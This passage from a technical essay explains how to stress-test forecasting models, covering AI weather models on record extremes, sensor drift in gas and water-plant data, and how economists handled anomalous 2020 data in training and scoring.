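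The experiment covers one network design and one kind of event, and it took a lot of computing, about a week on four data-centre processors for each of the 25 networks. It also doesn't show that AI models forecast strong cyclones badly when their training data includes examples. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one such model, FGN, predicted storm locations better than the leading physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though the peak winds it predicted were too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, now predicts intensity better than specialised regional models.

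### The trap of picking cases by their outcome

One option is to score a model only on extreme events. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then looked for places and times in 2020 that broke those records. Over all the 2020 data, most of the AI models had lower temperature errors than HRES, a leading physics-based forecast. On the record-breaking cases alone, HRES was better at almost every forecast horizon, and the AI models fell further short the more a record was exceeded. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

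Even a perfect forecast of the average looks bad when it is tested only on cases chosen for their extreme outcomes. Suppose that on many days the best possible forecast is 30 °C, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 °C. The days that turn out hotter than 33 °C average 33.9 °C, so the forecast is 3.9 °C too low on those days. On days above 35 °C, it is 5.6 °C too low. The error grows with the threshold even though no better forecast was possible, and a forecaster who always exaggerated the heat would score well on those days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

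Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, that HRES tended to win when only observed extremes counted, while AI models generally won on scores that emphasise extremes but include every case. The AI models mostly missed records, and HRES mostly raised false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated all forecasts in the same way and also found AI forecasts the most informative about extremes in most settings. However, Zhang and colleagues had also checked cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better, which supports their original result.

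Ensembles allow a fairer comparison because they give a range of possible outcomes, so a model can assign a probability to a record even when its average forecast isn't one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used thresholds fixed from past weather and scored every case in 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, the record probabilities from two AI ensembles had 21% and 24% lower errors than those from the physics-based ensemble.

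Including every case also has a drawback, because most cases are uneventful and can dominate the total score. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) splits the scores into cases with and without a record. WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles, beat the physics-based ensemble by 21% on heat records two days ahead, but about 99% of that gain came from cases where no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a reader who sees only the total might assume the model was better at predicting record heat.

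The safest way to choose a stress-test period is to select it by its conditions, score every date in it, and report the extreme days separately. The conditions should come from the model's inputs where possible. *Combining split-sample testing and hidden Markov modelling* (Guilpart, Espanmanesh and colleagues, 2021) divides 59 years of Senegal River records into states such as dry, normal and wet. Its hidden Markov model treats each year's flow as a draw from the distribution of that year's state and finds the most probable sequence of states. This can yield many contrasting periods, while the usual change-point test yields only two. But the labels come from river flow, which the river model has to predict. A year with unusually little flow for its rainfall is more likely to be labelled dry, and a model will tend to overestimate the flow in such years. Running the same method on rainfall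 would avoid that bias.

### Measuring how far a period lies from the training data

The simplest measure compares averages. If $\bar{x}_c$ is the average of some condition in a candidate period, $\bar{x}_{\text{train}}$ its average over comparable training periods and $s$ the standard deviation between those periods, the distance is

$$z = \frac{\bar{x}_c - \bar{x}_{\text{train}}}{s}.$$

For single days, Van Velthoven and colleagues compare the temperature with the record instead of the average. They define depth as $(x - r)/s$, where $x$ is the day's temperature, $r$ is the historical maximum for that place and month, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the yearly maxima. A positive depth means a new record. Dividing by $s$ accounts for differences in climate, since exceeding the record by 2 °C is more remarkable where the yearly maximum varies little.

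Checking one variable at a time can miss an unusual combination. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Average rainfall over the area reached up to 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data. The northward wind and the humidity were each within their earlier ranges there, but together they carried more moisture north than ever before.

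For two variables with distances $z_1$ and $z_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the Mahalanobis distance $D$ takes the combination into account:

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose temperature and rainfall have a correlation of −0.6 in the training summers. A summer that is 1.5 standard deviations hotter and 1.5 standard deviations drier than average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.7 from the training mean. An equally hot summer that is 1.5 standard deviations wetter than average has a distance of 3.4, because hot summers in the training data are usually dry.

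If a model was trained on many sites, the modeller should measure how far the stress-test period differs from the training data for all of them as well as for the local site, because a local record may be a milder test than it looks. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead, even though Dubai had never had a storm like it. Similar storms with as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and further tests suggest that the models had learned from those. The researchers did not test this directly by retraining the models from scratch without such storms.

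A large distance alone does not make a period a good stress test. The temperature changes in the Australian records had little effect on the models' errors, and a hot, wet summer may be rare without causing the water company problems. Distances between inputs also do not measure changes in how people respond to those inputs. If the company bans garden hoses during a drought, demand falls even if the weather stays the same.

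### Making the choice

The water company should start with the conditions in which a bad forecast would do the most harm, such as long hot spells and hard frosts that burst pipes, and test each one separately. It should include a pandemic year only if it expects to rely on the model during another pandemic. Artificial sensor faults also need a separate test because they change the readings but not the demand.

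Next, the company measures the candidates. In this invented example, the summers of 2016 to 2020 averaged 180 mm of rain and a daily high of 22.0 °C, with standard deviations of 40 mm and 1.0 °C between summers.

| Summer | Rain (mm) | Distance | Average daily high (°C) | Distance | Days hotter than any in 2016–2020 | Separate hot spells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | −2.25 | 24.5 | +2.5 | 9 | 3 |
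| 2023 | 200 | +0.5 | 22.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 190 | +0.25 | 21.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 120 | −1.5 | 23.6 | +1.6 | 2 | 2 |

The summer of 2022 is the best test of hot, dry weather, but the company had planned to use that year for validation. For the stress test, it can use a second split, training on data to the end of 2020, validating on 2021 and scoring on the summer of 2022. It must then choose the settings using 2021 alone. Shen's objection that withheld years are lost to training applies less here, because the company can still include 2022 when it trains the model it finally installs.

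The company then writes down the dates, the error measure and the pass mark before anyone scores the model. Raising the mark in Fowler's study turned 65 more cases into failures, so anyone who could set it afterwards could often choose whether a model passed. The mark should depend on how the model will be used. Here it might be an average error below 7% in every hot spell, and below the baseline's error on the same dates. The company should also compare the results with those from an ordinary summer because, as in the Australian catchments, some of the loss of accuracy may come from moving to any new period.

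Finally, the company should report how many separate events the period contained. If a model passes in all of $n$ independent events, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For three hot spells, the limit is 63%. It falls to 14% for 20 events and 5% for 59. Large datasets can have the same problem. Van Velthoven and colleagues had 5,129 cases of record heat in 2022, but only 28 exceeded the record by more than two standard deviations, and some of those were probably neighbouring points in the same heatwave. When they used a different dataset as the truth, the number of record-heat cases fell from 5,129 to 3,514. The water company's summer has 92 scored days, but its report should say that there were only three hot spells.

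## When the sensors drift

A model can do badly in a later test period because the world has changed or because a sensor has drifted. Suppose the water company's flow meter is accurate when new, but its error then grows steadily by 0.5 units a year, making it read too high. The company trains a model on the first three years of data and tests it on the fifth. On average, the meter reads 0.75 units too high in the training years and 2.25 units too high in the test year.

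A model that forecasts demand from the weather alone learns the meter's average error, so its forecasts are 0.75 units above true demand. In the fifth year they are 1.5 units below the meter's readings, so the error measured in the test is wrong in both size and direction. The table compares this case with three others. In the last one, demand rises by 2 units per degree and the thermometer drifts instead of the meter.

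| What changes | Model's input | Average error against the meter | Average error against true demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter gains 0.5 units a year | Weather | 1.5 too low | 0.75 too high |
| True demand grows by 0.5 units a year | Weather | 1.5 too low | 1.5 too low |
| Meter gains 0.5 units a year | Latest meter reading | About 0 | 2.25 too high |
| Thermometer gains 0.5 °C a year | Weather | 3 too high | 3 too high |

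In the first two cases the meter's readings are identical, so no calculation based on the readings and the forecasts can distinguish a faulty meter from growing demand. The four-score comparison would show ageing in both. If the model's other errors have a standard deviation of 2 units, the 1.5-unit offset raises its root-mean-square error from about 2 to $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$. Subtracting the average error brings it back to about 2, which shows that the increase comes from a constant offset, but not whether the meter or demand caused that offset.

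In the third case, drift makes the model look more accurate than it is. A forecast that repeats the latest reading has the same bias as the reading the company later compares it with, so it scores well while overstating true demand by 2.25 units. A model given the date as an input can do the same by learning the meter's upward trend. In the fourth case, the forecasts really are worse, and a company that relies on that thermometer should count the failure against the whole system, even though the model's equations are still correct.

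Real drift is less regular. Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not all those who drift are lost*, describe a sensor's reading as $\beta_0 + \beta_1 y$ plus noise, where $y$ is the true quantity and the baseline $\beta_0$ and sensitivity $\beta_1$ can each drift. Four oxygen sensors they kept in the same tank for 17 days lost sensitivity at very different rates. They also distinguish sensor drift from environmental drift, such as the effect of temperature on a humidity sensor's reading. Environmental drift can recur every year, so a test in the same season as the training data may not reveal it.

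### Drift that gives away the answer

Sensor drift can reveal a measurement's approximate date. If different classes were measured on different dates, a classifier can use the drift to get the right answer without learning how the classes themselves differ.

Metal-oxide gas sensors are prone to this because they change as they age and as earlier gases contaminate them. In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published 18,000 recordings they had made of ten gases over 16 months, using 72 such sensors in a wind tunnel. At least 17 later publications used the data to test methods of recognising gases. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) checked the recording times in the file names and found that the gases had been recorded in separate batches, often weeks apart, rather than in random order.

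Dennler and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could identify the gas before it arrived. Each recording lasts 260 seconds, and the gas enters the tunnel after 20 seconds. They trained a linear classifier on a random 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, using only a tenth of a second of readings at a time. With readings from the first tenth of a second, it identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% by guessing.

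Subtracting each sensor's initial reading is a standard correction for drift, and it reduced accuracy at the start of each recording to chance. But five seconds later, before any gas was present, the classifier was clearly better than chance again. The sensors also drifted during each recording, and this drift differed between batches.

To see how well the sensors could recognise gases without this help, the team picked three gases recorded close together in time, left out the sensor type that drifted most, and used a less affected sensor board. After the correction, accuracy was slightly above the chance level of 33% before the gas arrived and slightly above 60% afterwards. On the full data, with ten gases to choose from, it had been nearly 100%. Part of the fall may be due to the choice of board, which was to one side of the gas stream and probably received less gas, but that choice does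 not affect the 94.3%.

A chronological split can't fix a dataset in which each gas was recorded on its own dates, because the later period would contain gases that are missing from the training data. The problem has to be addressed during recording. Dennler and colleagues recommend presenting the gases in random order and measuring a reference gas frequently. If a random order is impractical, they suggest recording several batches of each gas at different times, so that training and testing can use separate batches. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025), for example, still uses the data as a benchmark.

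Vergara and colleagues had also published 13,910 recordings of six gases from a different, 36-month experiment. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) divided these into ten batches in date order. A random forest had an F1 score of 0.98 in ten-fold cross-validation that mixed the dates, and 0.56 when it trained on the first five batches and predicted the last five. An ensemble that Vergara and colleagues had built to compensate for drift fell from 0.98 to 0.29, the lowest score of the six models compared. Drift and the smaller training set both contributed to these falls, since the first five batches contain 3,633 recordings, while each round of cross-validation trained on about 12,500.

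### Breath tests in separate weeks

Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026), in *Breath-Dx*, tested electronic noses, which are arrays of gas sensors, as a way to screen for disease. They collected one breath sample from each of 1,234 people over 13 weeks. Each person was either healthy or had one of eight diseases. The models had to pick out one group from all the others. For each group, the team reserved certain weeks for testing and trained on the remaining weeks, so no week and no patient appeared in both sets. They published these AUC scores for a random split and for separate weeks:

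| Group | Model | Random split | Separate weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | InceptionTime | 0.812 | 0.746 |
| Hepatitis B or C | CatBoost | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Graphormer | 0.831 | 0.767 |
| Healthy | Convolutional network | 0.674 | 0.600 |

Poddiakov and colleagues put the average drop across all methods and diseases at 0.05 to 0.12 and attribute it to drift. The split is not strictly chronological. For lung cancer, they tested on weeks 8 to 10 and trained on data that included weeks 11 to 13, so the test resembles one round of blocked cross-validation. The test shows that the models do worse on weeks left out of training, but drift would be greater for a model used months after training.

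Another of their models predicted the day of a recording from the raw readings, with a median error of two to three days over a 71-day period. They trained it on the full dataset and describe no separate test set, so the true error may be larger. Even a rough date could help a classifier, because the patient groups were not spread evenly over the period. All the tuberculosis patients came in the last two weeks, to a second hospital where the only other participants were healthy. A classifier that could place a recording in those weeks could rule out seven diseases without any information about the patient's breath.

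Separating the weeks only partly removes this shortcut and does nothing about others. A model given only age and sex had an AUC of 0.729 for lung cancer, close to the 0.746 of the best model that used breath data.

### A water-treatment plant two and four years later

An alarm system can fail by raising too many alarms or too few. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) presents a cyberattack detector for a small working water-treatment plant that researchers use as a testbed. The detector learns how 51 sensors and controls normally behave together and raises an alarm when its error jumps. The team trained it on normal data from 2015 and set the threshold to give one false alarm in every 1,000 ten-second windows, or about one every three hours.

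On normal data from 2017, the detector raised three to four false alarms an hour, about ten times the intended rate. The same few sensors kept triggering them. Koistinen and colleagues consider this clear evidence of drift, but they did not examine the signals in detail, so the cause could be the sensors themselves or the way the plant was running.

They tested two remedies on data from 2019. They recalibrated the 2015 detector by resetting its alarm threshold with the 2017 data, leaving the model unchanged, and they separately trained a new detector on the 2017 data. Both remedies kept false alarms near the intended rate in 2019, but neither detected the 2019 attacks well. Another version of the detector, which monitored network traffic and message contents, caught only two of six attacks after either remedy.

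Six attacks are too few to show that this version had become worse. It had caught only about half of the attacks in 2015, and a detector that still caught half would catch two or fewer out of six about a third of the time. But the results show why a low false-alarm rate is not enough, because raising the threshold reduces false alarms whether or not the model still recognises an attack.

Koistinen and colleagues suspect that the plant's configuration, its operation or the processing of its data had changed, because new readings from an otherwise unchanged plant should have been easier to correct for. They also blame the limited set of network features, which they kept the same in all years to make the results comparable.

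### Adding drift on purpose

Stress periods chosen for their conditions rarely contain a sensor fault of known size, so a modeller can add artificial drift to the readings and compare the results with and without it. In *Learning to Transmit* (2026), for example, adding a steadily growing bias to a Chicago temperature record roughly doubled a model's average error at one of the drift rates tested. A version that kept updating itself had 12% to 18% less error across the drift rates, so updating recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

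A simulation can also show whether the errors matter. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 20 building zones for 30 days. A controller increased the ventilation whenever a sensor showed at least 1,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Saad Saoud compared its decisions with those of an ideal controller that used the true concentration, and varied the drift from zero to eight times a nominal level. After 30 days, a sensor's accumulated drift has a standard deviation of about 33 ppm at the nominal level and about 260 ppm at eight times that level.

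The share of decisions that differed from the ideal controller's rose from 1.2% without drift to 2.6% at the nominal level and 7.0% at eight times that level. But even at the highest level, the share of time above 1,000 ppm changed by only 0.2 percentage points and energy use by 0.3%. A test that counted only wrong decisions would have overstated the harm from drift. Smoothing the readings with a three-value median, a common precaution against noise, raised the share of differing decisions at nominal drift from 2.6% to 6.3% because the smoothed values lagged.

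These reassuring outcomes depend on the kind of drift. The simulated sensors drifted up and down at random, so unnecessary ventilation at some times and places roughly offset missing ventilation at others. A sensor that drifts steadily upward, like the water company's meter, would push every mistake in the same direction. Saad Saoud proposes testing a persistent bias next, and notes that the simulation was not calibrated to any real building.

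*Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations* (Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 anomaly detectors on seven datasets with added drift, noise and sensor failures. No detector was best in every case. Under logarithmic drift, the GANF detector's F1 score fell only from 0.795 to 0.783 on data from the same water-treatment testbed, but it fell to nearly zero on data from a water-circulation rig and from nuclear power plants.

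The benchmark also shows that a fragile design can score better on clean data. GANF normally learns which sensors influence one another. Fixing those links in advance raised its score on the clean water-treatment data by 0.5 to 1 points out of 100, but under the strongest drift the fixed version lost 7 to 8 points, while the original lost about 1.

Zhevnenko and colleagues applied this benchmark's artificial drift within each short input window, with randomly chosen strength, so every window contains a visible change. A real sensor that drifts over months has almost the same error throughout a window of a few minutes, so the model receives a shifted level with no visible trend.

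Injected faults also tend to be unrelated to what the sensor measures. In the wind tunnel, long-term drift was strongest on the boards near the centre line, where the gas was most concentrated, which suggests that gas exposure contributed to the drift. Sensors of the same age may drift together, and maintenance can reset some of them partway through a record. Adding independent drift to each sensor does not reproduce these patterns. The original record may also contain drift, in which case the "clean" score already includes its effects.

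### Telling drift from real change

Monitoring software can warn that a model's inputs or errors have changed, but the warning rarely identifies the cause. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists sensor degradation, ageing equipment and new operating regimes among the possible causes of the same kind of statistical change, and cautions that a model's error may rise only some time after the change. According to *TRACE* (2026), standard drift detectors can show that a change has occurred but not where it began.

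Finding the cause takes information from outside the model. For the water company at the end of the fifth year, the main checks would give these results:

| Check | If the meter has drifted | If demand has grown |
|---|---|---|
| Install an accurate reference meter for a week | Company's meter reads 2.5 units higher | The two meters agree |
| Read the calibration log | Error before each adjustment is well above zero | Error before each adjustment is near zero |
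| Compare with a second meter of another type | The difference between them grows | The difference stays the same |
| Plot residuals against the age of each meter | Residuals grow with age on every meter | Residuals grow on the same dates, whatever the age |
| Recalibrate the meter and score the model again | Forecasts go from 1.75 units below the readings to 0.75 above | Forecasts stay 1.75 units below the readings |

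The reference instrument provides the most direct check, but only while it is in place. In the oxygen experiment, the reference sensor was unavailable about 40% of the time. A calibration log can show drift over a longer period if technicians record the instrument's error before adjusting it. A log that contains only dates is still useful, because a jump in the model's error on one of those dates suggests that the instrument is the cause.

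Redundant sensors help detect drift because a real change affects all of them. Two meters of the same model and age may drift together and still agree, so the second should be of another type if possible. If there is no second sensor, a model can estimate the reading from other measurements. Hurst and colleagues cite a study of a footbridge that detected drift by estimating the bridge's temperature from the surrounding conditions and comparing the estimate with the embedded sensors' readings. Drift is harder to detect when the sensor controls the system. If a thermostat's sensor starts to read 2 °C too high, the heating keeps the reading at 20 °C while the room cools to 18 °C, and the record looks stable.

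A residual is the reading minus the forecast. A single meter's age increases in step with the date, so plotting its residuals against age can't separate drift from growth in demand. The company needs several meters with different installation dates, and it has to assume that each was accurate when new. Without that assumption, an old meter may differ from a new one because it was always wrong.

The last row of the table shows that the model still has an average error after the company recalibrates the drifting meter, because the model learned from readings that were 0.75 units too high on average. Someone who expected zero might wrongly conclude that the model was faulty too. The company should correct the old readings, retrain the model and score it again.

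### Corrections made with hindsight

Correcting old readings can leak future information if the correction uses later calibrations. Hurst and colleagues estimated how the baseline and sensitivity of four oxygen sensors had changed between calibrations, and compared the results with keeping each calibration until the next one. Using calibrations from both before and after each reading cut the squared error by over 90% for the sensor that drifted most and by about 23% for the other three. Using only past calibrations cut it by 30% for the sensor that drifted most and hardly changed it for the others.

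A model that receives inputs corrected with later calibrations will perform better in a test than it can in use. The test inputs should contain only the corrections that were available at the forecast origin. The values used for scoring, however, should be as close to the truth as possible, so the company should correct them with everything it has learned since.

### Labels and data processing drift too

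The target can change even if every sensor is accurate. The vineyard's disease labels came from fungicide records, so a grower who began to spray earlier would shift the labels even if the mildew stayed the same. Labels can also shift when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease or inspectors become stricter. To check for this, the modeller can ask the current labellers to relabel a sample of old cases without seeing the original labels. If they often disagree with the old labels, some of the model's apparent decline may come from the new standard.

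Changes in data processing can be just as hard to notice. A software update might alter the units, the averaging period or the way the system fills missing values. The modeller can test for this by running the same raw data through the old and new software and comparing the outputs, but only if the company has kept the raw readings and a working copy of the old code. Clocks also drift. In the oxygen experiment, the reference sensor's clock lost about 0.13 seconds an hour relative to the others, or nearly a minute over the 17 days. The team had to realign the records before comparing them.

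## What to do with anomalous years

A year can be unusual because of real events, even if every sensor works. In 2020, lockdowns closed offices and kept people at home, and many series changed more in a few weeks than they had in decades. A modeller whose data includes such a year has to decide whether to train the model on it and whether to score the model on it.

### What each treatment can show

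In rolling-origin evaluation, 2020 is a test year first and a training year afterwards, so the modeller can make these two decisions separately.

| Treatment of 2020 | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Score it, then train later models on it | How the forecasting routine performs over the whole record, disruption included |
| Score it, but never train on it | The same, for a routine that skips disrupted data when it refits |
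| Train on it, but don't score it | How the routine performs in ordinary years after learning from a disrupted one |
| Neither train on it nor score it | How the routine performs in ordinary years, with no evidence about disrupted ones |
| Score it separately as a stress test | How a model trained before 2020 performed in that disruption, alongside its score for ordinary years |

A single split can use an anomalous year for training or evaluation, but not both. The water company trains on 2016 to 2021, so it can keep 2020 in the training data or drop it. To test a model on 2020, the company needs a second split in which the training and validation periods end by 2019.

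Dropping dates from training means dropping every example that overlaps them. Suppose the company drops the 122 days from March to June 2020. Each training example has 28 days of inputs and 7 days of targets, so the company loses the 156 examples with origins from 23 February to 27 July. It shouldn't join the end of February to the start of July, because the model would then train on a jump that never happened.

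Values from dropped dates can also be used as inputs. A baseline that repeats demand from a year earlier uses 2020 values throughout 2021, so it may do badly in 2021 and make the model look good by comparison. A pretrained model may have learned pandemic patterns from other data, even if the company drops the pandemic period from its own.

### How much one year can change the average

Suppose a model's error is 5% in each of five test years and 20% in a sixth, anomalous year. The average error is 7.5% with the anomalous year and 5% without it. If such years recur once in six, the expected error is 7.5%, and excluding the anomalous year understates it by a third.

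For any other frequency $p$, the expected error in percent is

$$5(1-p) + 20p = 5 + 15p.$$

If such a year comes once in fifty, the expected error is 5.3%, and 5.0% is nearly right. But six years are too few to estimate $p$ well. With one bad year in six, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.4% to 64%, even if the years are independent, so the expected error could be from 5.1% to 14.6%. Better evidence about the frequency has to come from outside the test, such as from a long record of rainfall or epidemics.

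The company may be right to leave the year out if the flow meter was broken, because the 20% then doesn't measure the model's error. It should keep the year if the broken sensor supplied the model's inputs, since a sensor could break again when the model is in use.

If the company neither trains on the year nor scores it, analyzing the other years cannot recover the missing information. Li's proof about two possible worlds applies here too. If the tests cover a share $\beta$ of the record and the model's error on the other dates could differ by $\Delta$ between the two worlds, any estimate of the average error over the whole record is off by at least $(1-\beta)\Delta/2$ in the worst case.

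In the six-year example, $\beta$ is 5/6. If the dropped year's error could have been either 5% or 20%, $\Delta$ is 15 points and the bound is 1.25 points. Only an estimate of 6.25%, halfway between the two possible averages, is sure to be within 1.25 points of the actual average. An estimate of 5.0% could be off by 2.5 points.

The proof also requires that no run trains on the dropped year. If a model had trained on it, the model's parameters would depend on that year's data, so its scores in other years could contain some information about the dropped year. Li's practical example is a trading model tuned late in a rising market, which then fails when prices fall.

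### The economists' dispute over pandemic data

In the spring of 2020, economists had to decide what to do with anomalous data. Many forecast with vector autoregressions, and the crisis months were extreme enough to distort the models' parameters. Diebold (2020) called the pandemic recession "a massive burst of noise" in certain respects and warned that it could severely distort forecasts.

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, left the pandemic out of training. Their model combined 11 American series, including GDP, unemployment and share prices, from 1964 onwards. They fitted its parameters on data up to January 2020 and then published a forecast every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They gave the model new data as inputs but did not re-estimate its parameters.

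Its first forecasts were poor. In April it predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%, but GDP fell by 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. In May, once its inputs included the April collapse, it predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but GDP fully recovered within that time.

Training on the crisis months made the May forecast even worse. With those months, the central forecast for GDP at the end of 2020 was more than 40% below the December 2019 level, compared with about 20% without them. From July 2020 onwards, the model trained without them was about as accurate as the median of a survey of professional forecasters. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping only March to June 2020 and training on everything after that. They judged accuracy from graphs because they had only 17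 monthly forecasts, all from one recession and recovery.

Their approach assumes that the pandemic was a very large shock to an economy that otherwise worked as before. They note that if the pandemic changed how the economy works, the newest data should stay in the training set, and older data may need less weight. The water company faces the same question. If people went back to their offices in 2021, the lockdown months are a poor guide to later demand, but if many kept working from home, those months contain the first evidence of a lasting change.

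Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, proposed giving the crisis months less weight. Their model predicts a set of monthly series $y_t$ from earlier values:

$$y_t = C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $C$ and the $B$ terms are the parameters, $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock of ordinary size, and $s_t$ is a multiplier that equals 1 in normal months. Keeping $s_t$ at 1 during the crisis would treat those months as ordinary data, and setting it to infinity would be equivalent to dropping them. Lenza and Primiceri estimated $s_t$ from the data and got about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. The fitting procedure weights each month by $1/s_t^2$, so April 2020 counted about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month.

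With weights that small, the parameter estimates were close to those obtained by leaving out the three months. Treating the months as ordinary data gave explosive, unreasonable results. Lenza and Primiceri therefore accept dropping the data when estimating parameters.

They object to dropping the extreme months when the aim is to forecast, because a model fitted only to calm months assumes that future shocks will be equally small, which makes its forecast intervals too narrow. Their own model multiplies the normal size of shocks by a factor whose excess over 1 shrinks by about 20% a month from its May 2020 value. At that rate, shocks would still be about six times their normal size in November 2020 and more than twice their normal size in May 2021. The 20% was an assumption, because they had no data yet on how fast the shocks would fade.

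Schorfheide and Song later tried Lenza and Primiceri's method on their own data. In forecasts made in 2021, the central predictions were mostly similar however they treated the crisis. The intervals were narrowest when training ended in January 2020, slightly wider when it left out only March to June 2020, and wider still when it included every month. Lenza and Primiceri's method gave by far the widest intervals, which Schorfheide and Song considered unreasonable in hindsight because the estimated multiplier faded too slowly.

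A single recovery can't show how wide the intervals should have been, because a 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten, and checking this takes many separate episodes. Schorfheide and Song's results also give some support for wider intervals. In July 2020, unemployment fell faster than their model predicted, and its path left the 90% interval. Lenza and Primiceri have also softened their claim. In 2020 they wrote that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

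A year can be bad for estimating the parameters of the water company's model but still essential for setting a safety margin. If the company drops 2020 from training, it can still use the model's errors on that year to decide how much spare water to keep in its reservoirs.

### Scoring recessions and expansions separately

A few extreme months can also decide which model looks best. Siliverstovs, an economist at the Bank of Latvia, compared two ways of estimating quarterly GDP growth in the euro area just after each quarter ended, before the official figure came out. One was a factor model, which extracts a common signal from five monthly indicators, such as industrial production and exports. The baseline was the average growth rate up to that point. The test began in 2006, and these were the mean squared errors:

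| Quarters scored | Historical average | Factor model | Factor model ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 0.066 | 0.088 | 1.33 |
| Recessions up to 2019 | 2.146 | 0.577 | 0.27 |
| Recessions including 2020 | 24.482 | 9.030 | 0.37 |

Over all quarters up to 2019, the factor model's squared error was 61% lower than the baseline's, but in expansions it was 33% higher. The whole advantage came from recessions, and adding 2020 increased their influence on the average. Siliverstovs argues that researchers should report the two phases separately, because a combined average makes complicated models look better than they are in normal times.

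The opposing argument is that nobody knows in advance when a recession will start. A forecaster who has to commit to one model can't switch to the factor model just before one begins, and may reasonably accept slightly worse estimates in calm years for much better ones in a crisis. Scoring recessions alone would also reward a model that always exaggerates downturns, because economists identify recessions largely from GDP itself. Scores for record heat have a similar problem. Scores for expansions would reveal the exaggeration, so the two are best reported together.

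Separate scores also let readers apply their own estimate of how common bad years are. Suppose the model with errors of 5% in ordinary years and 20% in the bad year has a rival with errors of 6% and 12%. The rival has the lower average error over all six years (7.0% against 7.5%) but the higher error if the bad year is left out (6.0% against 5.0%). If a fraction $p$ of years are bad, the two models have equal expected error when $5 + 15p = 6 + 6p$, or $p = 1/9$. The rival is the better choice for anyone who expects bad years more often than one year in nine.

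### Removing flagged days and adapting to lasting change

Anomalies can also be much shorter than a year. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models that forecast heat demand a day ahead in a small district-heating network in Munich. The study flagged any day on which the recorded load was zero or negative, or at least three consecutive 15-minute readings were identical. Such readings can come from maintenance, faults or lost signals. The rule doesn't use any model's forecasts, so it can't favour one model by removing the days it forecast poorly.

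The team left out weeks with flagged readings when choosing settings, so that a brief fault would not determine the choice. The main test used all 366 days of 2024, and a second version left out the 24 flagged days. Leaving them out did not change the ranking of the 15 models, but it slightly reduced the errors of 14 of them. The best model's root-mean-square error fell from 12.5% of the average load to 11.8%.

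The rule flags suspicious readings but does not identify their causes, so Spoek and colleagues call them suspected anomalies. Three identical readings could also come from a steady load. A maintenance log would have been better evidence, but the team had no independently verified labels.

They also tested what happens when a change lasts. They trained eight types of model on 2020 and ran them on 2021 to 2024, either unchanged or with retraining on the latest year of data whenever a drift detector signalled a change in the load. The errors are again percentages of the average load, averaged over the eight types:

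| Year | Error without retraining | Error with retraining | Reduction | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.96 | 19.09 | 4.4% | 65 |
| 2022 | 19.55 | 17.62 | 9.9% | 26 |
| 2023 | 22.85 | 19.67 | 13.9% | 27 |
| 2024 | 20.69 | 16.89 | 18.4% | 31 |

Much of the change was permanent because the network kept growing during these years. If the team had treated every detected change as an anomaly and dropped the observations around it, the new models would have lost the data they most needed.

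The number of detections was a poor guide to how much retraining would help. The year with the most detections had the smallest benefit, and retraining reduced accuracy for two of the eight types. The detector also may not have been necessary. It signalled a change every ten days on average, and retraining on a fixed schedule might have worked as well, but the team did not compare the two.

The starting year, 2020, was unusual. The network serves hotels and offices, and the distribution of its heat load changed more than twice as much between 2020 and 2021 as between any later pair of years. The study doesn't separate the pandemic's effect from that of the network's growth.

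### Scoring 2020 without calling it normal

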